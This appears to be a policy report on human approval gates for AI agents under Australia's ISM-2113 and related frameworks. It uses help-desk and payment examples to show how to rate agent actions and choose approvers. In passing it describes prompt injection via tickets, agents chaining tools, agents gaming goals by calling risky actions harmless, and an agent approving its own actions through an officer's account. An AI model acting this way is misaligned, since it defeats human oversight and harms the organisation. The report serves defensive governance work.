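The conflict is most serious where volumes are high, and DTA cites faster, larger-scale service as one attraction of agents. If an agency's agent paid 5,000 small rebates a day, the addendum would allow a few people to watch for anomalies. But if each rebate counts as initiating a financial commitment, ISM-2113 calls for human approval of all 5,000, and no one would read that many requests carefully.

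The agency could have a person approve each day's batch before the bank receives it, provided that the authorising officer accepts one decision as approval of the whole batch. Or it could argue that paying a small rebate at a rate fixed by law is neither sensitive nor high-impact, and keep the gate for unusual amounts and changed bank details. The agency needs to include whichever position it takes in the security plan. Monitoring alone would be a weak candidate for an "alternate control", because the objective is to have a person decide before the money leaves.

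### Low-risk tasks and sensitive actions

In the six-agency guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". ISM-2113 is about sensitive and high-impact actions. A department that followed the guidance strictly would apparently never have an agent propose such an action, so approval gates would seem to be unnecessary there.

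Distinguishing tasks from actions makes the two easier to reconcile. Getting a database tool to run on a contractor's laptop is a low-risk task, but one way to do it is to make her an administrator, which is a high-impact action. An agent given the task can end up taking that action through its own planning or because of a prompt injection in the ticket. The agencies recommend mechanisms to ensure that agents approved for low-risk work "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities", and an approval gate is one such mechanism.

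That explains only some of the guidance. The agencies also recommend short-lived credentials for privileged actions, and human approval in addition to agreement among agents for high-stakes ones. This suggests that they expect some agents to be given high-stakes actions deliberately. The conclusion of the guidance is also less strict than its introduction. There the agencies advise deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks", and planning for unexpected behaviour until security practices and standards mature. On this reading, an organisation starts with low-risk work and can extend the agent's scope as evaluations justify it. However, the word "only" in the introduction counts against that reading, and the agencies do not specify what evaluation results would justify a wider scope.

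ASD's later publications support the softer reading. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published guidance on secure adoption of agentic artificial intelligence systems* (2026) records that ASD issued guidance on 24 July 2026 about adopting agents securely in cyber defence. Defending a network often requires access to sensitive logs and the power to cut off machines, so much of that work probably wouldn't count as low-risk. In September, ASD strengthened the wording of ISM-2113 but did not add a control confining agents to low-risk tasks.

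ISM-2113 sets a condition on certain actions if an AI application is going to take them, but it does not give permission for sensitive work. A department should decide whether an agent ought to have a task before designing a gate for it. If the help-desk agent proposes administrator rights twice a year, the gate is an extra safeguard on low-risk work. But at forty times a day, granting rights has become part of the agent's job, and the department is no longer following the six-agency guidance, however good its gate is. The department may depart from the guidance, which is only advice, but the authorising officer should know that it has done so before accepting the system's risks.

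### Manuals with no control on approval

Of these documents, the New Zealand manual is the most similar to the ISM. The *New Zealand Information Security Manual* (2025), from the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), is meant for government departments and agencies, though the GCSB also encourages local government and companies to use it. Version 3.9 appeared in April 2025, and the latest edition, from November 2025, is also numbered 3.9. Its controls use the words "must" and "should". *Te Aratohu Haumaru Mōhiohio i Aotearoa (NZISM) New Zealand Information Security Manual*, an overview by the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), describes the baseline controls as essential and says each agency decides whether to use the good-practice ones after assessing its remaining risk.

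The NZISM appears to contain nothing on approving AI actions. GCSB's *Change overview* (2025) lists version 3.9's changes to passwords, incident reporting, printers, wireless networks and other areas, and none concerns AI. *NZISM 3.5 to 3.9*, an independent comparison by jlaundry, covers every control added between January 2022 and April 2025, and none mentions AI. Controls from before 2022 predate today's agents. The November reissue could have added an AI control, though that would be surprising because it kept the same version number. A text search of the current manual would settle the question.

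New Zealand agencies still have some protection from general controls. One that jlaundry lists forbids shared credentials for administrator accounts, so a help-desk agent could not use a login shared by the whole IT team. But with its own account, it could make the contractor an administrator without anyone's approval and breach none of the controls added in those three years. NCSC-NZ's advisory *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (4 June 2026) relies on existing controls and compliance with the manual. For guidance on approving an agent's actions, agencies have to turn to the six-agency guidance, which NCSC-NZ helped write.

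The corresponding US document is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies use it to select protections for their systems. Revision 5, published in 2020, has general controls that an agency could adapt, including one on dual authorization, but none that mentions approval of an AI system's actions.

NIST is preparing overlays, which select controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue and adapt them to one kind of system so that agencies don't have to do that work alone. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline in January 2026, but the outline covers predictive AI, such as models that score or classify.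 Both agent overlays were still only proposals when NIST updated the project page in October 2026, so a supplier that claims to comply with "the NIST agent overlay" is citing a document NIST has not issued.

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that President Trump signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The subject of the overlays is the same, and what NIST now calls "SI agents" are ordinary AI agents.

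NIST did not change its earlier documents, so the concept paper and the outline keep the old name. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies also still used "AI". Anyone checking whether an agent overlay has been published should search for both names.

### The documents compared

The table includes ISM-2113 for comparison. "Not specified" means that the document leaves the choice to the organisation.

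| Document | Date | Force | What triggers approval | Who approves | Approval before the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISM-2113 | September 2026 (revision 1) | Control that an organisation can tailor if it records why | Sensitive or high-impact actions | A human, otherwise not specified | Yes |
| Six-agency guidance, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | May 2026 | Advice | High-impact actions or outputs, costly errors, deletion of logs | A human, otherwise not specified | Yes |
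| DTA addendum, AGT.1.2 | June 2026 | "Must", within best practice guidance | Human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions | Not specified | Not necessarily, since a human on the loop is acceptable |
| DTA addendum, AGT.3.6 | June 2026 | "Should", within best practice guidance | Decision points in the workflow | Human reviewers, otherwise not specified | Unclear |
| IMDA framework, version 1.5 | 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | Advice | High-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions, and limits set by users | A person with relevant expertise | Yes |
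| CSA addendum | 17 June 2026 | Advice, issued for consultation | Depends on the measures the system owner adopts | Depends on the system owner | Depends on the system owner |
| Government of Canada guide | Undated | Guidance for federal departments | Any change to a system's state, unless low-impact and trivially reversible | Not specified, but a named owner is accountable | Yes |
| UK code of practice | January 2025 | Voluntary | No list of actions | Not specified | Not specified |
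| New Zealand manual, GCSB | November 2025 (version 3.9) | "Must" and "should" controls | No AI control found | – | – |
| SP 800-53 | 2020 (revision 5) | Catalogue from which US federal agencies select controls | No control on AI actions | – | – |
| NIST overlays for agents | Not yet issued | None so far | – | – | – |

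## Deciding which actions need approval

ISM-2113 covers "sensitive or high-impact actions", which an organisation has to translate into settings its software can apply. The organisation first lists everything the agent can do and rates each action. It then bans the action, requires approval for it, or allows it and keeps a log. People must make these decisions before the agent starts work.

### Why people set the triggers

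Under the six-agency guidance, people rather than the agent decide when an action needs approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners don't explain this rule, but there are good reasons for it.

An agent that misjudges an action will probably also misjudge whether the action needs approval. If the help-desk agent treats administrator rights as a normal fix for a failed installation, it has no reason to ask anyone, so it would skip the gate when the department needed it. An attacker could also manipulate the decision by describing the change as routine in a ticket.

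The agent's goal can have the same effect. The agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. An agent told to close tickets quickly would meet that goal better by classing more of its actions as harmless.

A fixed rule is also easier to assess. The agencies warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, so an agent that asked for approval in ten tests might not ask in the eleventh.

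The rule can fail because designers can't foresee everything. Suppose the department lets its agent install approved software without asking, because staff can always uninstall it. But one laptop controls the door locks at a regional office, and the installation restarts it in the middle of the day. If only the type of action triggers approval, the installation goes ahead even if the agent has read a note in the equipment register not to restart that laptop.

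The department can recover some of what it loses by treating the designers' list as a minimum, so that the agent can add approval requests but never remove them. The agencies recommend something similar, that agents stop and escalate to a person in uncertain scenarios. The department still can't rely on the extra requests, because the agent may miss the note about the doors. An overcautious agent would also send the team leader many requests.

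IMDA's default of refusing actions that have no approval policy helps when somebody connects a new tool, but not with the laptop, where a familiar action was dangerous because of where the agent performed it. Some harm of this kind will get through, and the department should then correct its list. It can also learn from near misses, and the six agencies recommend prioritizing reviews of cases where a person refused an action.

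A vendor's default settings count as a designer's decision, so they comply with the rule. But the vendor doesn't know which laptop controls the doors, so the department should review the defaults itself.

### Listing what the agent can do

Criterion AGT.3.1 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* requires Australian agencies to identify all the tasks and goals in an agent's workflow. A list of tasks is a sensible start, but it isn't detailed enough for deciding which actions need approval. For example, the task "resolve software faults" doesn't show that the agent can create administrator accounts. The department needs a second list, taken from the agent's tools and the permissions on its accounts.

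Each entry should describe the most the tool can do, which is often more than anyone intended. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only its user's. It also helps to note whether the tool only reads or also changes things, and whether it reaches systems outside the organisation. An "update account" tool that can both correct a job title and grant administrator rights needs two entries, because the same rating can't fit both actions.

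Side effects are easy to miss. Editing a shared document may send an email to everyone who follows it, including people at other organisations. Other agents also belong on the list because, as IMDA notes, one agent can call another as a tool. Vendors also add functions in updates. The six agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, so the department can rate a tool again when it considers a new version for approval.

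### Rating each action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They don't provide a scale, but three levels for each factor are probably enough for most agents.

Impact is how bad the result would be if the action were wrong. IMDA lists several factors that raise it, including access to sensitive data, access to outside systems, and use in areas where few errors are tolerated, such as financial transactions. The rating should reflect the worst plausible case. For example, most changes to account rights are routine, but a tool that adds a user to a printer group may also be able to make that user an administrator.

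Likelihood covers attacks as well as mistakes. IMDA's factors include how freely the agent plans its own work, how complex the task is and whether the agent reads outside content. Reading outside content affects the risk of every tool the agent has, because a prompt injection in a ticket can influence any later tool call. IMDA suggests "taint tracing", which means mapping how untrusted data can move through the system. A tool that looks safe by itself may get a higher risk rating if the map shows that untrusted data can reach it.

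A change to a setting is reversible only if its effects can also be undone. The team leader can remove the contractor's administrator rights with one click, but she can't undo whatever someone did with them in the meantime. IMDA similarly notes that contracts and sales are hard to reverse because they create obligations to other people. How soon anyone would notice a mistake also matters. Staff can easily correct a wrong phone number in the directory, but they may not learn of it for six months.

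Multiplying the ratings into a single score, as some organisations will want to do, can give absurd results. Suppose each scale runs from 1 to 5. Wiping the payroll archive might rate 5 for impact, 1 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of reversal, for a score of 25. Ordering the wrong keyboards might rate 2, 5 and 3, for a score of 30, which would give it higher priority for an approval gate than wiping the archive.

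It is safer to treat high impact or sensitivity alone as enough to require a gate or a ban, which is also closer to the wording of ISM-2113. Reversibility and likelihood can then decide the borderline cases. Likelihood also helps in choosing between a gate and a ban, because if half of the agent's proposals are bad, reviewing them wastes the approvers' time.

### Ban, gate or allow

A ban is better than an approval gate when the agent rarely needs the action, when a person could do it just as quickly, or when an approver couldn't tell a good request from a bad one. For example, an approver who sees only a supplier's name and a new bank account number can't tell whose account it is, so their approval would add very little protection.

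A gate makes sense when the action is sometimes right and the approver can find out whether it is right this time. Each gate takes the approver's attention and makes the requester wait. Both burdens grow with every action the department adds to the approval list, and people can read only so many requests carefully.

Allowing an action and logging it suits work that is frequent, minor and easy to correct. Someone has to read at least a sample of the log, or the department will learn of mistakes only when people complain.

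AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a design guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, recommends three tiers of oversight because uniform oversight either slows routine work or lets a serious action through. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, medium-risk actions run while the operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. In Australia, a department that puts a sensitive action in the middle tier because the risk seems moderate will fail ISM-2113. AWS has no tier for banned actions, but it recommends automatic filters that remove policy violations before a reviewer sees them.

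Dayos, an automation company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, bans some actions. It replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent and scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles about 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as corrections to links between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the last 10 per cent, which include changes to security and permissions.

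The question about realistic review is a useful addition, because a gate achieves little if nobody can do the reviewing. But an Australian department shouldn't copy the automated tier unchanged. That tier includes password resets and access requests, and the person who lodged the ticket confirms the agent's proposal. An impostor who asks for a reset would also confirm it. Dayos regards these actions as fully reversible, but if the impostor has already read the user's emails, a second reset doesn't undo that. Granting an access request also usually changes someone's privileges, so it needs a gate.

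### Checking the list against the official examples

Ratings depend on judgement, so the department should compare its finished list with the examples in the ISM and the six-agency guidance. If an action matches an example but the agent can take it without approval, the department needs a reason that would satisfy an assessor.

*Changing privileges* includes removing them. Requiring approval for removals can do harm, because someone who left the department on Friday may keep her access until an approver handles the request on Monday. One solution is to have an ordinary script, instead of the agent, close each account on the leaving date in the personnel system.

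*Disabling security controls* includes switching off part of a control while the rest keeps running, as when an agent tells antivirus software to skip a folder or adds an exception to a firewall. It also includes changing the settings of the approval gate, which no agent should be able to do.

*Initiating financial commitments* covers more than payments. Accepting a quote or starting a free trial that renews at full price commits the department before it pays anything.

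*Transferring data outside the system boundary* overlaps with the six agencies' example of "network egress", or outgoing network traffic. The agencies' term is wider in one respect, because it covers even a web search, which sends out the search terms. If a department applied the term literally, an agent that looks up error messages all day would need hundreds of approvals. On a non-classified system, a department could reasonably allow searches once names and account details are removed, and require approval for uploads and messages.

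The last of the ISM's five kinds is actions that are *otherwise irreversible*. The Australian Signals Directorate offers these as examples of sensitive or high-impact actions, so the department can reasonably leave out those with trivial effects, such as sending a chat message to tell a colleague that her laptop is ready. A strict reading would include almost every action. The department should write its interpretation down, because an assessor may not share it.

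The six agencies also name system resets and the deletion of critical records and logs. Overwriting deserves the same treatment as deletion because, if a database keeps no history, an agent that replaces a correct entry with a wrong one destroys the original.

### An example: a help-desk and purchasing agent

Suppose the department from the earlier example also lets its agent buy equipment. The agent now has twelve tools, which the department rates as follows. "Error" covers both mistakes and manipulation by an outsider.

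| Tool | Impact | Likelihood of error | Can staff undo the effect? | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a colleague's role, manager and laptop | Low | Low | Nothing changes | Allow with logging | All staff can see these details in the directory |
| Answer and close a ticket from a staff account | Low | Medium | Yes | Allow with logging | The requester can reopen it |
| Install a program from the approved catalogue | Low | Medium | Usually | Allow with logging | The security team has already checked the programs |
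| Send a password-reset link to the phone number on file | Medium | Low | Partly | Allow with logging | The link goes only to the account's owner, provided that the number is right |
| Change the phone number on file | High | High | Partly | Gate | An impostor could redirect the reset link |
| Change an account's rights | High | Medium | Partly | Gate | Changes privileges |
| Restart a shared server | High | Medium | No, if people lose work | Gate | An approver may know that the payroll run is under way |
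| Email an outside address | Medium to high | Medium | No | Gate | May send data outside the system boundary |
| Order from a supplier | Medium | Medium | Only if the supplier agrees | Gate | Commits money |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | High | Rarely, once money has gone | Ban | Finance staff have to phone the supplier anyway |
| Pause antivirus software | High | Medium | Partly | Ban | Rarely necessary, and a technician can do it at the laptop |
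| Delete log entries | High | Low | No | Ban | The help desk never needs to |

The installation tool removes much of the need for the riskiest gate. If the contractor's database program is in the catalogue, the agent can install it without having to propose administrator rights. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests a similar arrangement for people, letting ordinary users install approved applications from a collection the organisation manages. A safer tool like this is worth looking for before adding a gate.

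The decisions on password resets and phone numbers depend on each other. Sending a reset link is fairly safe only because a person approves any change to the number that receives it. If the department later removed that approval to save time, an impostor could get the agent to change the number and then send the link, and the existing rating for resets would be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can chain tools in sequences that nobody anticipated. The department can't check every sequence, but it can check each allowed action against the tools that control its inputs.

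Two of the tools also need limits that don't fit in the table. The department doesn't let the reset tool act on administrators' accounts, because a mistake there would do far more harm. The tool for changing rights can't alter the agent's own account, even with approval. The six agencies recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges, and an approver could easily mistake such a request for routine maintenance.

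The department completely bans agents from deleting logs, which goes further than the quarantine the agencies recommend. The ban causes little inconvenience, since an ordinary scheduled job can clear old logs when their retention period ends.

### Hard cases

#### A command line that can do anything

Technicians will probably ask to give the agent a command line, which lets it type instructions directly to the operating system. This is one tool on the list, but it can do the work of the other twelve and much more. IMDA raises a similar concern about agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard, because they can do anything a person could do there.

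The department should rate the command line by the worst command its account can run, and that rating will be high. Requiring approval for every command would satisfy ISM-2113, but the team leader would have to review many technical commands that she may not understand.

Approving familiar commands in advance can let through actions that no one has reviewed. For example, a developer using Tencent's CodeBuddy might approve a command that fetches a page of documentation. Software that checks only the beginning of a command would also allow a later one that starts the same way but has a second instruction attached that writes a file. Scripts cause a similar problem, because approval to run a file called "cleanup" covers whatever the agent has since written into it.

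For the help desk, the best answer is to ban the agent from using the command line on live systems and build a separate tool for each command that technicians often need. The agent can still have a command line on an isolated test machine that has no real data, network connection or passwords. This takes more work at the start, and the agent will sometimes be unable to fix an unusual fault.

#### Small payments that add up

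Letting an agent place orders under $500 without approval avoids the tedium of reviewing every small purchase, but it doesn't cap total spending. The agent could place forty orders of $480, totaling $19,200, without any of them needing approval. This could happen without any intent to evade the limit, for example if forty people requested the same monitor.

The limit should therefore apply to totals as well, for example per supplier and per week, and the agent should need approval for any order that would take the total over the limit. The limit should also count the full cost of a contract. A software licence at $40 per person per month for 200 staff costs $8,000 in the first month, but $288,000 over a three-year contract.

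Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's framework, limits how much its payroll agent can transfer. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that includes the maximum total transfer, calculated as base salaries plus a margin. Hardware blocks any transfers above that total. This limits the loss, but the agent can still send money to the wrong person within the limit. The department should combine its limit with a fixed list of suppliers whose bank details the agent can't change.

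As with small rebates, an organisation that allows small orders without approval has to argue that the orders are neither sensitive nor high-impact. Low totals make that argument much easier to defend.

#### An email that nobody can recall

IMDA lists sending communications as an example of an irreversible action. Requiring approval for every email would be excessive, though, because the risk depends mainly on who receives the message and what the agent can put in it. A notice that reads "Your ticket is now closed", sent to an address the department already holds, can do little damage even if it goes out by mistake. Free text or an attachment sent to an address the agent found in a ticket could disclose almost anything the agent can access.

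The department can let the agent send the fixed notices without approval and require approval for all other messages. The agent can write drafts freely, provided that it can't send them. A five-minute delay before sending also helps a person who notices a mistake just after approving a message, but it doesn't replace the approval.

#### Reading without changing anything

An agent that opens someone's medical leave records could then include the information in a reply, an order or a request to another system. IMDA adds that the risk grows if the agent has a memory that lasts from one session to the next. A simple rating based on reversibility would make opening the records look safer than closing a ticket, because opening them changes nothing that would need to be reversed.

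The term "read-only" can be misleading. In the case study of Tencent's agent, one command makes a full backup of a database. The agent correctly explains that the original will not change, but the backup is a second copy of every record and may have weaker protection than the original.

If the agent doesn't need the data, the department should ban access. Terminal 3 keeps salary figures and bank details away from its payroll agent and gives it reference codes instead. If the agent does need the data, the department has to choose between a gate on reading and a gate on sending information out of the system. A gate on reading protects people's privacy but interrupts work that is mostly harmless. A gate on sending interrupts less, but the department has to find every way information can leave. For the help desk, it makes sense to allow lookups of one colleague's basic details, gate any export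 of the whole directory and ban access to medical records. Under ISM-2113, reading may need approval in its own right if the data are sensitive enough.

#### Approving a plan or approving each step

To set up a new employee, the agent might create an account, add it to three groups, order a laptop and email an outside training provider. The team leader could approve each gated step separately or the whole plan at once. If she reviews the whole plan, she can see how the steps fit together and might notice that one of the groups has nothing to do with the job. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before they approve it, which is quicker than refusing requests one by one.

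An agent's plan can change after it is approved. If a laptop is out of stock, the agent might choose one at twice the price. If a group no longer exists, it might pick another with wider access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related weakness, in which a system checks permissions only once, at the start, and an attacker later exploits the outdated decision.

Approval of a plan should cover a gated step only if the plan names the exact action, its target and any limit on cost. For example, the plan should say "add her account to the Payroll Readers group" rather than "arrange the access she needs". If the agent departs from the approved plan, it has to ask again. An assessor could reasonably accept such a plan under ISM-2113, since a person has approved each action before the agent takes it. For steps with very serious consequences, a second approval just before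 the action is worth the delay, because circumstances may have changed since the first.

#### One agent handing work to another

Suppose the help-desk agent stops placing orders and instead passes requests to the finance branch's purchasing agent. If the department's gate applies only to the help-desk agent's ordering tool, the purchasing agent can order a laptop without anyone's approval.

In one scenario from the six agencies, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems and contracts, and other agents come to trust it. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

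The gate should therefore apply to the order itself, whichever agent places it. In the help-desk agent's list, the department should treat the handover as another tool and rate it by the most serious action the receiving agent can take without approval. It should rate the creation of temporary helpers the same way, and a helper should never have fewer restrictions than the agent that created it. The agencies recommend requiring approval before an agent delegates work, unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

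If both agents have gates, two people may approve the same laptop. Keeping only the last agent's gate is usually better, because the price and supplier are final by then. But an approver in finance won't know why the contractor needs a laptop unless the original ticket is attached to the request.

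## Deciding who approves

ISM-2113 does not specify who must approve an agent's action. The "human users" in its explanation may include only the person who gave the agent its task. The phrase could also mean people in general, because the Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) *Guidelines for system access* (2026) treats services and AI agents as users too, and ASD calls the person who set the task "the invoking user" in ISM-2157. On either reading, that person may approve the action, and the control does not require an independent approver.

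In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advised individuals to keep a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor what their agents do. For someone using an agent alone, that human can only be the user, so ASD seems to think the user's own approval is worth having.

Other controls can bring in a second person. Under ISM-1507, which counts towards every maturity level of the Essential Eight, organisations validate requests for privileged access when they are first made. For ordinary access, ASD expects a manager "or another appropriate authority" to confirm that the person needs it. If the contractor asked the help-desk agent for administrator rights and then approved the change herself, a human would have approved the request, but nobody would have really validated it. A good starting point is therefore to ask who would have to approve the same action if no AI were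 involved.

### Four possible approvers for one payment

Suppose a procurement officer asks the finance branch's agent to pay an invoice for forty laptops at $2,000 each. The agent reads the invoice, matches it to an order and proposes a payment of $80,000. Three things could be wrong:

- The department paid the same invoice last month.
- An attacker changed the bank account on the invoice.
- The officer ordered from a friend's company, which will never deliver the laptops.

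The second is a common fraud. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for personnel security* (2025) describes attackers taking over a supplier's email account, editing the bank and contact details on real invoices, and sending the invoices to customers from that account. The phone number on the invoice may therefore also be the attacker's.

The table compares four choices of approver, assuming twenty such payments a month and checks that take the officer one minute, the finance manager five, and anyone else twenty.

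| Approver | Duplicate invoice | Changed bank account | Officer's own fraud | Staff time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer who set the task | Caught if he remembers the first payment | Probably missed | Not stopped | 20 minutes |
| The finance manager, for the payment system's owner | Probably caught | Caught if she compares it with earlier payments | Probably missed | 1 hour 40 minutes |
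| A separate reviewer in accounts | Caught | Caught if she phones the supplier on a known number | Caught if she confirms delivery with the storeroom | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| The reviewer and the officer's manager | Caught | Caught if either phones the supplier | Caught unless both miss it or help him | 13 hours 20 minutes |

#### The user who set the task

The procurement officer knows what he asked for, so he is the person most likely to notice if the agent misreads the invoice and proposes $800,000, or if a prompt injection leads it to pay a company he has never heard of. He is also already at the screen, so approving takes him almost no extra time.

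The person who set the agent's task is a poor check on an altered invoice if he was expecting an invoice from that supplier. His approval also doesn't protect against his own fraud, or against an attacker who has taken over his account, since the attacker could set the task and then approve the result.

#### The owner of the system or data

Under ISM-1071, every system has a designated owner. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for cyber security roles* (2026) makes owners responsible for the secure operation of their systems and lets them delegate daily management to a system manager. An owner or manager often knows things that the user doesn't, such as which records are too sensitive to send out.

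In the example, the finance manager can see the earlier payment in the ledger, but she doesn't know whether the laptops arrived. She also receives requests from every branch whose agents make payments, so she may become a bottleneck. It is also not always clear who the owner is. The payment goes through her system, but the money comes from the IT branch's budget, so the department has to decide in advance which of the two owners approves. If the owner also set the task, the user is again approving his own request.

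#### A separate reviewer

The reviewer in accounts had no part in the request and doesn't report to the procurement officer. In her twenty minutes, she finds the order, asks the storeroom about the delivery and phones the supplier on the number already on file. The department should already be doing some of this, because ISM-2126 calls for identifying the requester through an independent channel or an authentication method agreed beforehand.

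She is less likely than the officer to notice that the agent has matched the invoice to the wrong order for similar laptops. The payment also has to wait until she is free, and a small office may have nobody to fill her role. For agencies that can't divide roles, the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state government guideline, calls for compensating measures such as closer personnel security and more auditing. A council with a single finance officer could have an outside accountant check all of its agent's payments each month. The monthly check would find a fraud, though possibly too late to recover the money.

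#### Two people together

Dual approval protects against a single approver who is careless or corrupt, or whose account an attacker has stolen. The Missouri guideline rests on the principle that two authorised people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone.

Dual approval works best if each person checks something different. The officer's manager can confirm that the branch needed the laptops and that the price is reasonable, while the reviewer confirms the delivery and the bank account. If both look at the same summary, the second approval adds less, and each may assume the other has confirmed the details by phone. Dual approval also takes twice the staff time, and the payment waits for the slower approver.

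For this payment, one separate reviewer is enough if the department has paid the supplier before at the same account. A new supplier or a changed account justifies a second reviewer. ASD's threshold for considering dual approval is "exceptionally consequential", which $80,000 hardly is in a large department but could be in a small agency. The procurement officer should look at the proposal first, since he can catch the agent's misunderstandings in a minute, but his confirmation shouldn't count as one of the required approvals.

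### What makes an approval valid

An approver should have the authority to take the action personally. A procurement officer who may spend only $50,000 shouldn't be able to release $80,000 just because an agent prepared the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of a similar problem, the "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged agent to do what they couldn't do directly. ISM-2157 limits an agent's tools to the access of the person who invoked it, but it doesn't cover the approver's access, so the department has to set that limit itself.

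The approver also has to be competent to judge the action. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a copy of controls from the US catalogue SP 800-53, sets the standard that the two people who approve a system change must have the skills to determine whether it correctly implements what the organisation agreed to. Authority and competence often belong to different people. For example, a director may have the authority to approve a firewall change that only the network engineer understands. In that case the engineer can check the change and the director can approve it, as long as the engineer's opinion is on record.

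The software has to verify the approver's identity when she approves. A voice on the phone or a message in a chat window is weak evidence, because an attacker can imitate either. Under ISM-2077, organisations don't use email as a separate channel for authenticating people, so a one-word email reply is also weak evidence of who approved a payment. The approver should sign in with her own account, preferably with a second factor such as a security key.

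Finally, nobody should approve through the agent's own account, because the record would look as if the agent had approved its own proposal. It is more dangerous for the agent to approve through an officer's account. If it operates the officer's web browser while he is signed in, it might be able to press "Approve" itself, and the log would show his name.

### Making an approval attributable

Three of the controls ASD introduced in September help investigators establish who did what. Under ISM-2133, each agent has its own identity, separate from staff accounts. Under ISM-2134, the organisation keeps a register of its agents and regularly verifies it. Under ISM-2135, each entry in the register identifies the agent, its owner and the job it does for the organisation. It also lists all the agent's identities and logins, its permissions, and the tools and data stores it can access.

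Suppose somebody misuses the contractor's new administrator rights a week after the help-desk agent granted them. If the agent had used the help-desk officer's account, the log would show only that the officer made the change. With separate identities, the log can show that the officer set the task, the agent proposed the change, the team leader approved it and the agent carried it out. Investigators can look up in the register who owns the agent and what else it could have reached.

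None of the three controls mentions approvers. The log has to record who approved each action, and the organisation needs a separate list of who was entitled to approve it. The organisation can build this list from the record it already keeps under ISM-0407, which covers each person's level of access, who authorised it and when it was last reviewed. The right to approve an agent's actions is a kind of access, so it belongs in that record.

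An assessor can also use the register to check quickly whether an approver's account is among the user accounts that the agent uses. If it is, the agent may be able to approve its own actions. If several approvers share an account such as "finance approvals", the log can't show which of them approved an action. ISM-0415 allows shared accounts only if they are strictly controlled and each person who uses them is identifiable.

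An out-of-date register can mislead investigators. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) notes that staff often create agents outside the usual process for deploying software, and an agent can easily remain after its owner leaves the job. ASD recommends managing agents' identities like service accounts and disabling them when nobody needs them.

### Separation of duties and two-person rules

The US catalogue covers independent approval in more detail than the ISM's AI controls do, with two measures that are not specific to AI.

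AC-5 covers separation of duties, which means dividing a process so that no single person controls all of it. The aim is to make abuse difficult without an accomplice. For example, one person might order laptops, a second record their delivery and a third pay for them. STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties* reproduces the control, which requires organisations to identify and document the duties that need separating, and then "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties".

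AC-3(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires organisations to "enforce dual authorization" for privileged commands or other actions they choose. The discussion adds that dual authorization mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute", and that organisations consider rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion. Both passages appear to be current, since the August 2025 changes listed on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) page do not revise either.

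Using an agent can accidentally undo a separation of duties. If one agent places the order, records the delivery and prepares the payment, tasks that three different people used to do, a single prompt injection can influence all three steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating agents' duties too, with roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the example, the agent that reads invoices could not pay them. This limits the damage from a bad invoice, but one corrupt officer could still instruct all three agents, so people's duties need separating as well.

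The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, a fuller copy of the discussion, notes that violations can span several systems. The procurement officer might be "jsmith" in the ordering system and "john.smith" in the payment system, where he is listed as an approver. Software that compares only account names would accept him as a second person. The discussion also recommends that different staff administer access controls and audit functions. By the same reasoning, whoever maintains the list of approvers shouldn't be able to edit the approval log.

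AC-3(2) does not prevent the person who requested an action from being one of its two approvers, so an organisation that wants two independent approvers has to add that rule. The catalogue gives examples of actions that might need two approvers, while ASD's explanation of ISM-2113 gives none. Its control for system changes has a two-person version, and Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, a copy of older wording, describes another for moving or deleting audit records. The six agencies recommend approval by only one person for log deletion.

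#### The European two-person check

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act applies a two-person rule only to high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a person out of a crowd by their face. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

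The rule therefore doesn't cover an agent's payments or changes to accounts. A recital to the Act also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, so the check is less independent than it sounds. The word "separately" is still worth using for dual approval, since it rules out one person simply endorsing the other's conclusion.

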